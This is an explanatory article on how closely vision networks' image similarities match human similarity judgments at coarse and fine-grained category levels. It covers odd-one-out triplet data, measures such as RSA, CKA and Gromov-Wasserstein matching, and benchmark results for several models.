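# Coarse and fine-grained similarity in human and machine vision

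## Similarity judgments, network representations and levels of category

Almost everyone can tell at once that a dog resembles a wolf more than it resembles a lorry. Vision networks, the programs that recognise what a photograph shows, also treat some images as more alike than others, and psychologists and computer scientists compare these similarities with human judgments. How well the two agree depends on whether the comparison is between broad categories or within one. A network may separate animals from vehicles, as people do, but group the animals in a way that few people would accept.

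### From an image to a vector

A photograph enters a vision network as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and rescales the numbers from the layer before. Near the end of the series, the network produces a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which is its representation of the image. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) ran most of the experiments in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* on ViT-B, a standard network of moderate size whose vector holds 768 numbers. They took the vector from a late layer because earlier work had found the closest match to human behaviour there.

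A single number in the vector need not mean anything to a person, so researchers look at how vectors relate to one another. Each vector can stand for an arrow from a common starting point, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

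Take an invented network whose vectors have three numbers instead of 768:

- dog: (4, 3, 0)
- wolf: (3, 4, 0)
- lorry: (0, 3, 4)

Every arrow here has length 5. The cosine for dog and wolf is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. For dog and lorry it is 9 / 25 = 0.36, and for wolf and lorry 12 / 25 = 0.48. Doubling all the numbers for the dog would not change these values, since cosine similarity does not depend on length.

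In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) scored twelve networks against human similarity rankings using three measures of distance, and cosine gave the best score for every network. On the full image set, ResNet50 scored 75.2 per cent with cosine and 69.0 per cent with straight-line distance, where chance was 50 per cent. So part of any reported gap between people and a network comes from how the researcher measures distance between the network's vectors.

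### Collecting human similarity

Psychologists cannot directly observe people's mental representations, so they infer similarity from behaviour, for example by asking for ratings. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017), people rated pairs of images from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar). Five of the image sets each covered one domain (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture or vegetables), and a sixth mixed domains.

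Another way to measure similarity is to have people arrange pictures on a screen and use the distance between pictures as a measure of dissimilarity. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants arranged object images inside a circular arena by how similar they seemed, and repeated this with different numbers of objects until the arrangements reached a set level of consistency.

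Most of the work on networks relies on the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images (a triplet) and picks the one least like the other two. Guessing succeeds one time in three. Each choice also identifies the remaining two images as the most similar pair, so it gives information about all three pairs, and nobody has to interpret a numerical similarity rating.

The third image sets the context for comparing the other two. Roads and Love give the example of a beer bottle, which resembles cigarettes if one thinks of age limits and a soda if one thinks of drinks. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces this difficulty to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 rejected the idea that similarity is a distance in a geometric space because human judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. The cosine between two fixed vectors is symmetric and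 ignores context, so in the invented network, dog and wolf score 0.96 whatever the third image is.

### Two triplets and three levels of category

Suppose a person sees the dog, the wolf and the lorry, and clicks on the lorry. For the network, the researcher computes the cosine for each pair, finds the highest (dog and wolf, 0.96) and takes the remaining image, the lorry, as the network's answer. The network and the person therefore agree. The size of the gap between cosines doesn't affect the score, so 0.96 against 0.48 counts the same as 0.96 against 0.95.

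If a fox with the vector (5, 0, 0) replaces the lorry, its cosine is 0.80 with the dog and 0.60 with the wolf. Dog and wolf remain the closest pair, so the network's answer is the fox. People may well disagree with each other. Those who go by ancestry or build will put dog and wolf together and pick the fox, while those who think about where the animals live will pick the dog, because the other two are wild. Neither choice is a mistake. If most people pick the dog, the network fails to match them on this fine-grained comparison, even though the same vectors match them on the coarse one, where every animal is closer to every other animal than to the lorry.

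Psychologists describe such scales by category level. *Animal* is a superordinate category, *dog* a basic one and *dachshund* a subordinate one. The labels vary somewhat. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) give *mammal* as the superordinate category for a dog and put *animate* above it. They also note that human representations lean towards the basic level. Dog, wolf and fox are three basic categories within one superordinate category, so the triplet is finer than dog, wolf and lorry but much coarser than a choice among three dachshunds.

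The similarity structure of a network, or of a group of people, is the whole pattern of which items lie close together and which lie far apart. Its global, or coarse, structure is how broad categories are arranged relative to one another, and its fine-grained structure is how items are arranged within a category.

### THINGS and the pull towards broad categories

The largest collection of odd-one-out choices comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with 26,107 photographs. The concepts are picturable nouns in American English. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes them as basic-level categories, such as dog, car, spaghetti and foot, and reports 27 superordinate categories. *THINGSplus* later added 26 more superordinate categories.

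In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) gathered the choices online, using one photograph for each concept. They told participants to attend to the object but did not specify what should make one the odd one out. After dropping careless responses, they kept 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. This is under half a per cent of the 1.06 billion triplets possible with 1,854 images, but it covers every pair of concepts at least once and the average pair about eight times.

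Hebart and colleagues drew the triplets at random, which favours broad comparisons. If the concepts were spread evenly across the 27 superordinate categories, about 89 per cent of triplets would span three categories, and only about one in 730 would stay within one. Real categories differ in size, which raises the second figure somewhat, but a triplet like dog, wolf and fox is still rare. The 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore treats THINGS choices as a record of mainly superordinate structure. Roads and Love had the same problem with 50,000 images. Most random trials would have shown people something like a fire engine, a banana and a squid, which could lead to idiosyncratic or random answers. To measure fine-grained similarity, they had to choose most comparison images from the 500 closest to the image in question, according to their current similarity estimates.

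THINGS contains some finer-grained information. When Hebart and colleagues enlarged it from 1.46 to 4.70 million choices, a model fitted to the choices predicted seven of eight separate sets of within-category ratings better than before. However, because the choices used only one photograph per concept, they don't show how people would compare two photographs of the same thing.

### The dissimilarity table and the human agreement ceiling

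Similarity structure fits into a table with one row and one column for each image. For the invented network, subtracting each cosine from 1 gives:

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Wolf | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Fox | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lorry | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0 |

The lorry's row in the table shows the coarse structure, and the three animal pairs show the finer structure. Human similarity judgments can be arranged in the same kind of table. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, sixteen volunteers judged 92 object images. Their averaged table covered 4,186 distinct pairs and showed four main clusters, one of them for images of humans. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates a human table with a network's table for the same images, but it has weaknesses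 when coarse and fine distinctions are mixed.

Because people disagree with each other, a score against human judgments should be compared with the human agreement ceiling, which is how often one person matches the majority of other people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues computed this ceiling for Levels, their set of odd-one-out choices sorted by scale, in which five people answered each triplet. They compared each person's answer with the majority of the other four and averaged the results over all triplets.

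The ceiling on THINGS is about 68 per cent, the rate at which different people agreed when Hebart and colleagues showed them the same 1,000 triplets. When one person saw the same triplet twice within a session, the two answers agreed about 86 per cent of the time, though memory may have helped because only 16 to 20 trials separated them. Much of the disagreement between people therefore seems to come from stable differences in how they judge, and less of it from carelessness. A network that scores 50 per cent has covered about half the distance from guessing (33 per cent) to the ceiling. A network can also exceed the ceiling, because one that tracks the average opinion may match the majority more often than a single person with their own habits of judgment does.

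The ceiling varies with the kind of triplet. In Levels it is 61.92 per cent for coarse triplets, whose three images come from different categories, 65.92 per cent for three images from the same category, and 89.21 per cent when two images share a category and the third does not. Coarse triplets are not necessarily easy to judge. Their images are drawn from 717 categories, one of which is dogs. A triplet can contain two kinds of animal and a lorry, which makes the choice simple, but it can also contain a lorry, a dog and a banana, which leaves a lot of room for opinion.

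### What "local" and "fine" refer to

Papers on this subject use "local" and "fine" to mean at least three different things, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

Here "local" refers to the few images whose vectors lie closest to a given image. In their 2023 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues altered a network's vectors and then checked, for each of 50,000 photographs, whether its original nearest neighbour was still among the closest few. This check compares the altered network only with its original version and uses no human judgments, so a network could pass perfectly even if people saw no similarity between neighbouring images.

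The fine-grained triplets of Levels and the single-domain ratings of Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths both measure how people judge similarity within a category, but the categories differ in breadth. The rated animals could belong to quite different species. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues drew all three photographs from one subclass of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, so a participant might see three pictures of the same breed of dog that differed only in posture, colour or setting. Under the instructions, participants could choose for semantic or perceptual reasons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) contrast "coarse-grained semantic" with "fine-grained perceptual" alignment, so the two differ in the kind of similarity as well as its scale. They found that people understand a network's internal features better when its coarse-grained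 alignment is high, but that fine-grained alignment does not predict this understanding.

Levels uses the term "class-boundary triplets" for sets in which two images share a class and the third belongs to another, such as two dachshunds and a terrier. The class labels determine the answer. A network trained to name breeds has had direct practice at this task, and its success doesn't show how it represents the dachshunds relative to one another.

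A single network can have some of these three properties without the others. For example, it may separate dachshunds from terriers so well that a dachshund's nearest neighbour is always another dachshund, but arrange the dachshunds by the lighting of the photograph, whereas people would arrange them by posture.

### The puzzle

This literature contains two opposing claims about scale. One is that networks preserve local similarity structure but lose global structure. In the published version of *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) write that networks capture how people relate dog breeds to each other, but capture the relation between dogs and fish, which are both animate but look nothing alike, much less systematically. Yet most of the unmodified networks in the same paper also fell well short of the human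 ceiling on fine-grained triplets, so the claim cannot hold for every sense of "local".

The other claim is that networks match people on broad categories but miss fine distinctions. The clearest support for it in the 2025 paper comes from networks after realignment, which is further training to bring their similarity structure closer to human judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained to sort images into eight classes agreed with THINGS judgments better than every ready-made network in the comparison, but this result bears only on the coarse part of the claim. Neither finding shows that an ordinary, unmodified network has good coarse structure and poor fine structure.

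A network that shares the broad human categories and only divides them further may represent human concepts in finer detail, and words like "dog" will describe its groupings fairly well. If its groupings instead cross the boundaries between human categories, the network can label nearly every picture correctly without sharing the concepts behind the labels.

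## Measuring agreement separately at coarse and fine scales

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the most common way to compare a network with people, combines all scales into one number. That number usually depends mostly on the broad categories. Several other measures separate the scales, but each can fail in a different way.

### Representational similarity analysis step by step

RSA starts from two dissimilarity tables for the same images, one from humans and one from the network. Both tables are symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal matter. There are n(n − 1)/2 of these for n images, or 15 for six images and 1,717,731 for the 1,854 images of THINGS. The researcher lists these entries in the same order for both tables and correlates the two lists.

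Pearson's correlation uses the distances themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks. Muttenthaler and colleagues prefer ranks because human and network similarities come from different sources and may not be on the same scale. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also uses ranks and computes a separate correlation for each participant and each network layer.

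With odd-one-out choices, the human similarity table is computed from a model fitted to those choices. For THINGS, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, gave each object a vector of non-negative numbers, starting with 70 per object, and adjusted the vectors until they predicted people's choices. They then computed the table from these vectors.

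The correlation also needs a ceiling, because people's tables differ. Researchers usually estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table with the group average, and for the lower bound, they first leave that person out of the average. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that the upper bound is biased upwards because each person contributes to the average, and the lower bound is biased downwards because it uses less data.

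### A high correlation with the fine structure reversed

Take three animals and three vehicles, and a model that keeps people's distances between the categories but reverses their order within each one:

| Pairs | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Horse–donkey, van–car | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Horse–cow, van–tractor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Donkey–cow, car–tractor | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All nine animal–vehicle pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

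The Pearson correlation over all 15 pairs is about 0.88, which most researchers would report as good agreement. But it is about −0.93 among the three animal pairs, and the same among the three vehicle pairs. Using ranks does little to resolve this discrepancy, since Spearman's correlation is 0.85 overall and −1 within each category.

The overall figure is high because 94 per cent of the variance in the human distances comes from the gap between the nine between-category pairs, which are all at 0.9, and the six within-category pairs, which average 0.27. Differences among the within-category pairs account for the remaining 6 per cent. A model that put every within-category pair at 0.27 would have no fine structure, but it would still score 0.97.

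The imbalance is worse in larger image sets. Here 40 per cent of the pairs lie within a category, but if the THINGS concepts were spread evenly over 27 categories, fewer than 4 per cent of their pairs would.

Takahashi and colleagues make the same complaint about RSA, but they blame its fixed mapping, in which the researcher decides in advance that the human representation of a horse corresponds to the network's. The example suggests a simpler cause, pooling all the pairs, because correlating only the within-category pairs exposes the reversal even though the mapping stays fixed.

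### Correlating within categories

The simplest remedy uses the same two tables and a category label for each object. The researcher drops every pair of objects from different categories, correlates the two tables within each category and averages the correlations. Muttenthaler and colleagues do this with the ratings that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths collected. They average over the five single-domain sets and report the mixed set separately.

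The correlation has to be computed within each category before the results are combined. Suppose that people and the model both place the vehicles further apart than the animals, with distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the vehicles, but the model reverses the order of the distances within each category. The correlation is −0.93 in each category, but +0.46 when the six pairs are pooled, entirely because people and the model share the difference between the two categories.

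A correlation also ignores the size of the distances. A network that placed the animals 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 apart would correlate perfectly with people while barely distinguishing them. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) treats low dissimilarity within a category as a sign of invariance, meaning that the system responds similarly to all the category's members. The average within-category distance is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

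Noise also matters more within a category, because distances there tend to span a narrower range and disagreement between people takes up more of it. This makes the upper bound of the noise ceiling especially misleading. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out that for pure noise the upper bound approaches 1/√n with n participants, which is 0.25 for sixteen people. In the paper's brain recordings from the moments before a picture appeared, when there was no response to the picture for participants to share, the upper bound averaged 0.128 and the lower bound 0.000.

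### Triplets drawn by level

An overall score on odd-one-out choices can hide the scale at which a model agrees with people, just as a correlation can. The six objects make 20 triplets, and 18 of them mix animals with vehicles. The model makes the same choice as people in all 18 but not in the two triplets drawn from a single category. It therefore scores 90 per cent overall but zero on the fine-grained triplets.

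Levels avoids this by fixing the type of each triplet (coarse, fine-grained or class-boundary) before anyone sees it. Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited 508 people online and kept 473, after excluding those who did badly on easy check trials, often ran out of time or did not finish. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet, giving nearly 30,000 different triplets.

The levels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are kinds of dog or bird, so drawing classes at random would have shown dogs and birds far too often. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore merged the classes into 717 superclasses and made each superclass equally likely to be chosen. When a triplet included images from a superclass with several classes, they picked one class at random and took all of those images from it.

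This gives an accuracy for each triplet type, and each type has its own human agreement ceiling. Odd-one-out accuracy doesn't reflect how close a decision was. To partly make up for this, Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared uncertainty. They used response time as a sign of people's uncertainty. For the network, they turned the three pairwise similarities into probabilities and computed the entropy, which is high when the three are nearly equal. If the network matches people in this respect, its entropy should be highest on the triplets that people take longest to answer.

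None of the three types covers three different classes from the same superclass, such as three breeds of dog. Levels therefore can't directly test how a network arranges breeds relative to one another, even though breeds are the standard example of fine-grained similarity. Five answers are also a small sample, and when one person is held out, the other four can split two against two.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

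Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two sets of distances for the same images. For each image, the researcher lists the k closest images according to each set, where k is a chosen number, and compares the two lists. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that uses Jaccard similarity, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Averaging over all images gives a score between 0 and 1.

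The measured agreement can depend on the choice of k. In the six-object example, the horse's nearest neighbour is the donkey for people and the cow for the model. The nearest neighbours of the other five objects also differ, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0. For k = 2, both lists for the horse contain the donkey and the cow, and the overlap is 1 for every object. This is because each list now includes all the other objects in the category, so the overlap no longer depends on their order.

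The same k can also refer to quite different scales depending on the image set. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked neighbours among photographs that include 50 of each ImageNet class, so a dachshund's closest image may well be another dachshund. The THINGS similarity data has only one photograph of a dog, so its closest neighbour has to be something other than a dog. Collecting enough human judgments to find an image's true neighbours among thousands is hard, which is one reason researchers mostly use this measure to compare networks with each other.

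### Large and small principal components

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same images, and the vectors need not have the same length. The researcher stacks each set as a grid with one row per image and subtracts the mean of each column. If X and Y are the resulting grids, the linear version is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. To see which scale dominates the score, it helps to rewrite it in terms of principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the images differ most, the second is the direction that captures most of what is left, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let uᵢ be the list of the images' positions along it, scaled to length 1. With a prime for the second network:

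CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances. Suppose two networks each have one component with variance 10, which they share, and one with variance 1, which is unrelated to the other network's. Their CKA is still 100/101, or about 0.99.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore computed CKA twice more on vectors with 768 components. They used only the largest 10 components to compare global structure, then only the other 758 to compare what remains. In the invented case, the second calculation would give 0.

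Large components correspond only roughly to broad categories. A large component can reflect a common type of background, and in a set full of dogs it may well separate one group of breeds from another. The cut-off at 10 is also a choice. CKA compares vectors, which people do not supply, so a high score shows only that two networks resemble each other.

### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

With all these measures, the researcher tells the computer which items correspond. Gromov-Wasserstein matching withholds this information. The inputs are a human table D and a network table D′ without the names of the objects, and the method looks for the correspondence that makes the two tables agree best:

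GWD = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Γ is the transport plan, a grid with a row for each human object and a column for each network object. The entry Γᵢₖ is the weight of the match between human object i and network object k. With n objects, each row and column adds up to 1/n, so the plan can't match every human object to the same network object.

For example, people place the horse and the donkey 0.1 apart. If the plan matches the human horse to the model's horse and the donkey to the donkey, the model's distance is 0.4 and the penalty is (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09, multiplied by the two weights. If it matches the horse to the model's cow and keeps the donkey, the model's distance is 0.1 and the penalty is zero. Swapping horse with cow and van with tractor removes every penalty, so the total distance is zero.

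The object names are used only for scoring. An object counts as matched if the largest entry in its row is in its own column, and the matching rate is the share of objects that are matched. For the category matching rate, the largest entry can be in the column of any object in the same category. The plan with the two swaps matches two of the six objects to themselves, or 33 per cent, and all six to the right category. Comparing the two rates separates the model's correct coarse structure from its faulty fine structure.

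On THINGS, random matching gets about one object in 1,854 right, or 0.05 per cent. Takahashi and colleagues put chance for matching categories at around 15 per cent, using 20 broad categories. A stricter baseline for fine structure is a matching that puts every object in the right category but shuffles the objects within each category. On average, it would get one object per category right, or about 1.6 per cent of the 1,283 concepts in the 20 categories. A matching rate of 1 or 2 per cent can therefore come from coarse structure alone.

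The best plan is hard to find because the objective has many local optima, plans that no small change improves although a better plan may exist elsewhere. Takahashi and colleagues add an entropy term, −εH(Γ), which makes the search smoother by favouring plans that spread their weight. They tried 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, each from a new random starting plan, and kept the plan with the lowest distance, calculated without the entropy term. They also report the plan with the highest matching rate among the 500. Picking that plan requires the names as well as the distances, so they compare it with the best of 500 random plans.

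The method can show a large difference between two sets of similarities that correlate about equally well with human ratings. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision. These ratings correlated at 0.71 with distances in LAB, a standard colour space, and at 0.77 with ratings from the language model GPT-4. The method correctly matched only four colours (4.30 per cent) for LAB but 85 (91.4 per cent) for GPT-4, compared with a chance rate of 1.08 per cent.

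### What a failed match leaves open

A high matching rate is strong evidence of shared fine structure, because 85 colours are very unlikely to match correctly by chance. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the fine structure differs. If the model in the six-object example had exactly the human distances, the three animals and the three vehicles would still have the same pattern of distances, so a plan that matches every animal to a vehicle would also give a distance of zero. The search could return this plan and report a matching rate of 0 per cent for a model that agrees with people perfectly. Exact symmetries of this kind are unlikely among 1,854 objects, but approximate ones could still lead to a wrong matching.

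The search can also miss a good plan because, as Kawakita and colleagues note, it isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum. On THINGS, many networks trained with labels or captions matched objects only at chance level in the plan with the lowest distance, but about 10 per cent of objects matched in another of the 500 plans. Even coarse structure can go undetected. Some networks trained on images alone matched categories only at chance level in their lowest-distance plan, but when Takahashi and colleagues clustered the same networks' vectors, the clusters followed the human categories about as well as the clusters from networks trained with labels did.

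The scoring is also strict, because matching a horse to a donkey counts as a complete miss, just like matching it to a van. The objective compares the sizes of distances, so a network could rank every pair as people do and still match badly if it made the small distances too similar to each other.

Finally, two systems can both have fine structure but differ in it. Kawakita and colleagues also tested people with red-green colour blindness. Their ratings correlated with those of the typical group at 0.57 but matched only 7.53 per cent of the colours. They still distinguish many colours but arrange them differently. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that networks trained on images alone lack the fine-grained structure of human object representations. Their matching results are consistent with this conclusion, but correlations within each category would test it more directly.

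### Which measure answers which question

Yan and colleagues report that surveys and benchmark studies have found no single measure that captures every aspect of similarity. The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the network and people broadly agree across a varied set of objects? | RSA over all pairs |
| Does the network order the members of a category as people do? | RSA within each category |
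| Does it make the same choices as people at a given level? | Odd-one-out triplets sorted by level |
| Do two networks, or two versions of one, give an image the same closest neighbours? | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
| Do two networks share their main directions of variation, or the minor ones? | CKA on large or small principal components |
| Are the distances alone enough to tell which object is which? | Gromov-Wasserstein matching |

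A claim that networks get fine-grained similarity right or wrong by human standards needs evidence from the second or third row.

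## Where unmodified vision models agree with people

The idea that networks get close neighbours right but the larger arrangement wrong goes back at least to 2016. Later measurements support a weaker version and show how other researchers could reach the opposite conclusion.

### Animal photographs and the lost divisions

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, collected similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs among 120 animal photographs, with ten people rating each pair. They compared these ratings with similarities from three networks trained to name objects, computed as the inner product of the two photographs' vectors (the numerator of cosine similarity). R², the share of the variation in human ratings that a network's similarities account for, was 0.43 for VGG16, 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.32 for CaffeNet. Hand-designed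 image features from before deep learning reached 0.008.

This was a fair result for networks not trained to judge similarity. Peterson and his co-authors also built trees by repeatedly joining the most similar images and groups. The tree from human ratings had nine easily interpreted clusters, but the tree from VGG16 lost much of this structure. It still placed zebras next to other zebras, but it lacked the major divisions between kinds of animal. With a later set of animal photographs, VGG's similarities grouped primates with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea animals. These divisions are broad only relative to the image set, since they all fall within the superordinate category *animal*.

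The information needed for the divisions was still present in the vectors. Peterson and colleagues recovered it by giving each feature, meaning each position in the vector, its own weight:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here sᵢⱼ is the predicted similarity of images i and j, fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, and wₖ is the weight of that feature. For all images at once this is S = FWFᵀ, where F has one row per image and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Ridge regression fitted the weights to the human ratings while penalising large weights. Without the penalty, a network with 4,096 features could fit 7,140 ratings partly by chance. On pairs left out of the fitting, R² rose to 0.84 for VGG16, 0.72 for GoogLeNet and 0.69 for CaffeNet. The major divisions also reappeared, mostly through changes to the top branches of the tree.

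In the invented network with the dog, wolf, fox and lorry, when every weight is 1, the inner product is 24 for dog and wolf, 20 for dog and fox, and 12 for wolf and lorry. Lowering the second feature's weight to 0.25 reduces dog and wolf to 15 and wolf and lorry to 3, but leaves dog and fox at 20. This moves the lorry much further from the animals, but it also changes the dog's nearest neighbour from the wolf to the fox. A weight that repairs the coarse structure can therefore disturb the fine structure. Reweighting can also make the vectors less useful for other purposes. When Peterson and colleagues used reweighted features to sort photographs into 19 kinds of animal, the classifier's score fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

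### Six image sets

A follow-up, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, extended the comparison to six sets of 120 images. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings. VGG was again the best network on every set:

| Image set | Agreement between people | Raw R² | Reweighted R² | Reweighted R², unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
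| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The raw figure for animals is higher than in 2016 although the ratings are the same. The researchers standardised the features this time, which may explain the difference.

The networks matched people about as well on the mixed set (the last row) as on the five single-domain sets. Raw R² was 0.37 for the mixed set and averaged 0.36 for the others. Dividing by the agreement between people gives 0.53 for the mixed set and an average of 0.49 for the rest. If networks were good within categories and bad across them, the mixed set should have scored lower. The domain matters far more than whether a set mixes categories, since VGG did three times as well on animals as on furniture.

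Reweighting also improves predictions less for new photographs than the ordinary test suggests. In that test, both photographs in a held-out pair could have appeared in other pairs during fitting. The "unseen images" column gives results without this overlap. Averaged over the six sets, R² rises from 0.37 to 0.68 in the ordinary test but only to 0.49 with unseen images, so about two fifths of the gain carries over to new photographs.

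Weights fitted to one domain predicted other domains poorly. Those fitted to animals gave an R² of 0.11 on fruits and 0.02 on furniture, well below the raw features. Fitting one set of weights to all six domains together doubled R² from 0.30 to 0.60. The researchers also fitted weights to five domains at a time and reported R² values between 0.53 and 0.63 as predictions of the sixth. Those values are hard to interpret, because the one for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the agreement between people, and the one for animals, 0.53, is lower than the raw features achieved without any fitting.

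A learning experiment provides better evidence that the reweighted similarities are closer to people's. The researchers divided new images into two, three or four categories, using either the raw or the reweighted similarities, and had people learn the categories by trial and error. People learned the categories based on the reweighted similarities more accurately. This test does not depend on similarity ratings of the new images, and categories that made no sense to people should have been hard to learn.

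### Scores on Levels

Levels gives a more direct comparison because it has separate triplets for each scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested eight networks on it before any realignment. The numbers are percentages of triplets on which the network chose the same image as most people, and guessing would give 33.33.

| Network | Trained on | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
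| ViT-S | Images with labels | 40.08 | 51.30 | 92.23 |
| ViT-B | Images with labels | 36.10 | 46.04 | 88.73 |
| ViT-L | Images with labels | 35.45 | 40.75 | 93.67 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 42.99 | 49.36 | 70.37 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Matching images to captions | 46.88 | 53.44 | 81.96 |
| SigLIP So400m | Matching images to captions | 50.24 | 57.27 | 90.42 |
| DINOv1 | Images alone | 52.44 | 62.92 | 90.09 |
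| DINOv2 | Images alone | 57.38 | 57.72 | 89.74 |
| *Human agreement ceiling* | | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

In their main text, Muttenthaler and colleagues report agreement of 36.09 to 57.38 per cent for coarse triplets and, excluding DINOv1, 46.04 to 57.72 per cent for fine-grained ones. Both ranges omit ViT-L, whose lower scores on both kinds of triplet appear only in the supplement.

ViT-L is the clearest case of a network that is good at one kind of similarity and bad at the others. It has the best score in the table, above the human ceiling, on class-boundary triplets, where two photographs show the same class and the third does not. It has the worst scores on the other two kinds. Its agreement with people is barely above chance on coarse triplets, where all three classes differ, and only a little higher on fine-grained triplets, where all three images come from one class. Size doesn't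 help here, since the smallest of the three ViTs trained with labels agrees with people best on both coarse and fine-grained triplets.

The share of the distance from chance to the ceiling that a network covers is a fairer comparison across columns than the raw percentage. ViT-B covers about 10 per cent of that distance on coarse triplets and 39 per cent on fine-grained ones, while DINOv1 covers 67 and 91 per cent. By this measure, seven of the eight networks agree with people better within classes (fine-grained triplets) than across them (coarse triplets). The exception is DINOv2, which covers 84 per cent on coarse triplets and 75 per cent on fine-grained ones. Even on fine-grained triplets, only DINOv1 comes near the ceiling, and the three networks trained with labels cover between 23 and 55 per cent of the distance.

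Older networks vary just as much, so describing networks trained with labels as one group would obscure their differences. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels like the three ViTs, scored 46.46 per cent on coarse triplets, ten points more than ViT-B, and 49.98 per cent on fine-grained ones. Inception v3 scored 82.28 per cent on class boundaries but 35.76 per cent on fine-grained triplets, which is close to chance.

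The networks' errors on coarse comparisons are sometimes easy to understand. ViT-B represents lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they share texture, colour or background. A person who sees a lizard, a leaf and a horse may well pair the two animals, while these visual similarities could lead the network to pair the lizard with the leaf.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested seven newer networks on the ratings of the six image sets. Here too, five had a higher average correlation on the single-domain sets than on the mixed set, with DINOv1 at 0.474 against 0.299 and ViT-B at 0.234 against 0.092. DINOv2 and SigLIP ViT-B showed the opposite pattern. VGG, an older network, showed no such gap on the same images.

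The triplets that are difficult for a network also differ from those that are difficult for people, even when the two often pick the same image. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.014 and 0.184 on coarse triplets and between 0.047 and 0.160 on fine-grained triplets. It was higher on class-boundary triplets, between 0.208 and 0.432.

### Two Gemini models

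Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's Gemini models, which take both text and images. They showed each model three images in sequence and asked which was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with most people on 55.0 per cent of coarse, 58.8 per cent of fine-grained and 89.2 per cent of class-boundary triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3, 61.3 and 89.9 per cent.

The researchers describe both models as especially weak on coarse triplets, but they are using their own realigned networks as the comparison, and those networks exceed the human ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro covers 98 per cent of the distance to that ceiling on coarse triplets and 86 per cent on fine-grained ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

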